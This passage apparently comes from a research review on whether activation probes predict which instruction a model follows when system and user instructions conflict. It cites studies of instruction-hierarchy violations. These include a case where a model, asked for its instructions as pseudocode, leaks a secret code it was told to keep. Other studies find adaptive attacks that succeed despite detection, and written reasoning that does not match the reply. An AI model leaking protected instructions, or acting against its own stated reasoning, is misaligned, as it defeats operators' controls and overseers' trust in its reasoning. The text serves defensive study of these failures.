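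However, a request can itself reveal the user's intent. If someone asks how to steal a car, a direction for bad intent may reflect only the request, not anything else the model has inferred about the user. A test of the user persona would keep the request fixed, vary the description of the user, and compare the probe with a classifier given the same description.

The table grades the main results by the three tests.

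| Result | Timing | Baseline | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role readings and compliance (Ye and colleagues) | Pass | Beat prompt length only | Pass, since the probes learned only from tagged web text |
| Attention shift (Gupta and Tembey) | Pass | No text classifier | Partial, with one prompt layout |
| Outcome probe (Qin and colleagues) | Pass | Works with the developer's wording fixed | Not shown |
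| User-persona vectors (Ghandeharioun and colleagues) | Pass | Not shown | Not shown for new personas |

The role readings come closest to passing all three. The most useful addition would be a comparison with a good text classifier. The exposure probe is not in the table because it predicts what the prompt contains rather than how the model behaves.

### Three ways to break the hierarchy

Even a perfect reading of a model's decision might not predict its reply. Kariyappa and Suh divide violations of the instruction hierarchy into three kinds by where the model's written reasoning first goes wrong.

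| Failure | What the reasoning does | In the pirate case |
|---|---|---|
| Missed instruction | Omits or misstates a relevant instruction | It never mentions the English rule |
| Wrong resolution | Identifies the instructions but misses the conflict or ranks them wrongly | It decides that the French request takes priority |
| Failure to carry out the decision | Reaches the right conclusion, which the reply then violates | It concludes that the reply must be in English, and the reply is in French |

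To see how often each occurred, the researchers placed zero, four or eight ordinary exchanges between conflicting system and user instructions. The conflicts included 541 over rules such as word counts and 1,860 over safety. A program checked each reply, and an evaluator model read the reasoning behind the failures.

The main kind of failure depended on the model and the task. On rules such as word counts, with no exchanges inserted, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B failed mostly because it resolved the conflict wrongly. With more text inserted, it increasingly missed the system's instruction. Gemma-4-31B shifted in the same direction but failed less often. In safety conflicts, Qwen still failed mostly because it resolved the conflict wrongly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed mostly because it didn't carry out the right decision after reaching it.

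In one safety conflict, the system message contained a secret code and an instruction not to reveal it. The user asked for the system instructions as pseudocode. The model's reasoning included the point that the code must not appear, but its reply translated the instructions faithfully, including the code.

Such cases limit any probe that reads only the decision. Suppose a model faces 1,000 conflicts and decides to follow the system's rule in 900 of them, but breaks it anyway in 50 of those. In the other 100, it decides to follow the user and does so. Even a perfect probe for the decision would miss 50 of the 150 violations, though it would predict the outcome correctly 95% of the time. A probe trained on actual outcomes might catch some of those 50 if the activations also contain signs that the model will fail to carry out its decision.

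The diagnosis is uncertain because written reasoning is not a complete record of what a model computes. When a model concludes in its reasoning that it should reply in English but replies in French, it may have decided on English and failed to write in it, or the computation that chose the language may never have followed the written conclusion. In the second case, a probe could in principle predict the French reply even though the reasoning was misleading. Kariyappa and Suh treated the reasoning as evidence and didn't compare it with activations.

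They also tested two ways to prevent violations. In one, a second copy of the model checked the prompt for conflicts while the first answered. If it found one, the first copy started again with a warning. Some attacks that adapted to the model's replies still succeeded, and the check had detected a conflict in almost all of those cases. This is further evidence that detecting a conflict isn't enough to prevent a violation.

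In the other approach, the model reviewed its own draft and rewrote it if necessary. This cut violations of rules such as word counts by 81 to 99% across three models. Reviewing a draft doesn't predict what the model will write, but it can catch a failure to carry out a decision, which checking the prompt can't. Reviewing the draft increased the median response time by 48%, compared with 17% for checking the prompt.

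### Persona and conflict on the same prompts

A literature search found no study that measures a model's position in persona space and the outcome of an instruction conflict on the same prompts. Zhong's experiment comes closest, but it combines a persona direction with refusal rather than with the outcome of an instruction conflict.

Two related studies measure behaviour rather than internal geometry. In one, *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five models system prompts that assigned equal authority to two opposing personas, such as a risk-seeking and a risk-averse adviser. When asked directly, the models said in 72% of replies that the two were incompatible, but they said so in only 22% of their answers to ordinary tasks. In 45% of those answers they followed one persona. Another 30% looked like compromises, but a judge model found that 35% of these leaned to one side.

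*Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) instead places conflicting personas at different levels of authority. It uses 100 pairs of personas and asks the model to introduce itself.

In both studies, the instructions conflict over which character the model should play. A persona reading taken before the reply might predict which instruction the model follows, but it wouldn't show whether persona affects conflicts over anything else. A better test would assign the model a character and then present a conflict over something separate, such as language in the pirate prompt.

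A researcher could take characters at many distances from the default Assistant, combine each with the English-French conflict, and swap which side asks for which language. The position on the Assistant Axis would have to come from the last prompt token, because the usual measurement averages over the reply and so fails the timing test. Several replies per prompt would give the probability of each language. The researcher could then fit

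log(P(English) / P(French)) = b₀ + b₁s + b₂x + b₃sx

where x is the position on the axis, with higher values closer to the Assistant. The variable s is 1 when the system asks for English and the user for French, and −1 when they swap.

The two terms that contain x distinguish a preference for English from a tendency to follow the system message. A positive b₂ means that characters closer to the Assistant write more English, whoever asks for it, while a positive b₃ means that they follow the system message more often, whichever language it requires. For example, if b₁ is −1, b₃ is 0.5 and the other two coefficients are zero, a character at x = 0 follows the system message 27% of the time and one at x = 2 follows it 50% of the time, whether it asks for English or French. If b₂ were 0.5 and b₃ zero instead, going from x = 0 to x = 2 would raise compliance with the system message from 27% to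 50% when it asks for English, but lower it from 27% to 12% when it asks for French.

The test would also need trials that give each instruction on its own, since a character might write poor French even without a conflicting instruction. Laddha and colleagues included 9,840 such trials in their study of conflicts. Repeating the analysis on other conflicts, such as those over length or format, would show whether b₃ reflects the system's authority in general.

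The baseline test would compare the axis position with a text classifier that reads the character's description and the rest of the prompt. The classifier could predict well, since Lu and colleagues found that the text of the latest user message explained much of where the next reply fell on the axis. For the transfer test, the researcher would fit the equation on some characters and conflicts and predict the outcomes for others. If the axis position predicted those outcomes better than the text classifier did, it would be the first evidence that the geometry of personas helps predict which instruction a model follows. The researcher could then move the activations along the axis, leaving the prompt unchanged, to test whether the position itself affects the choice.
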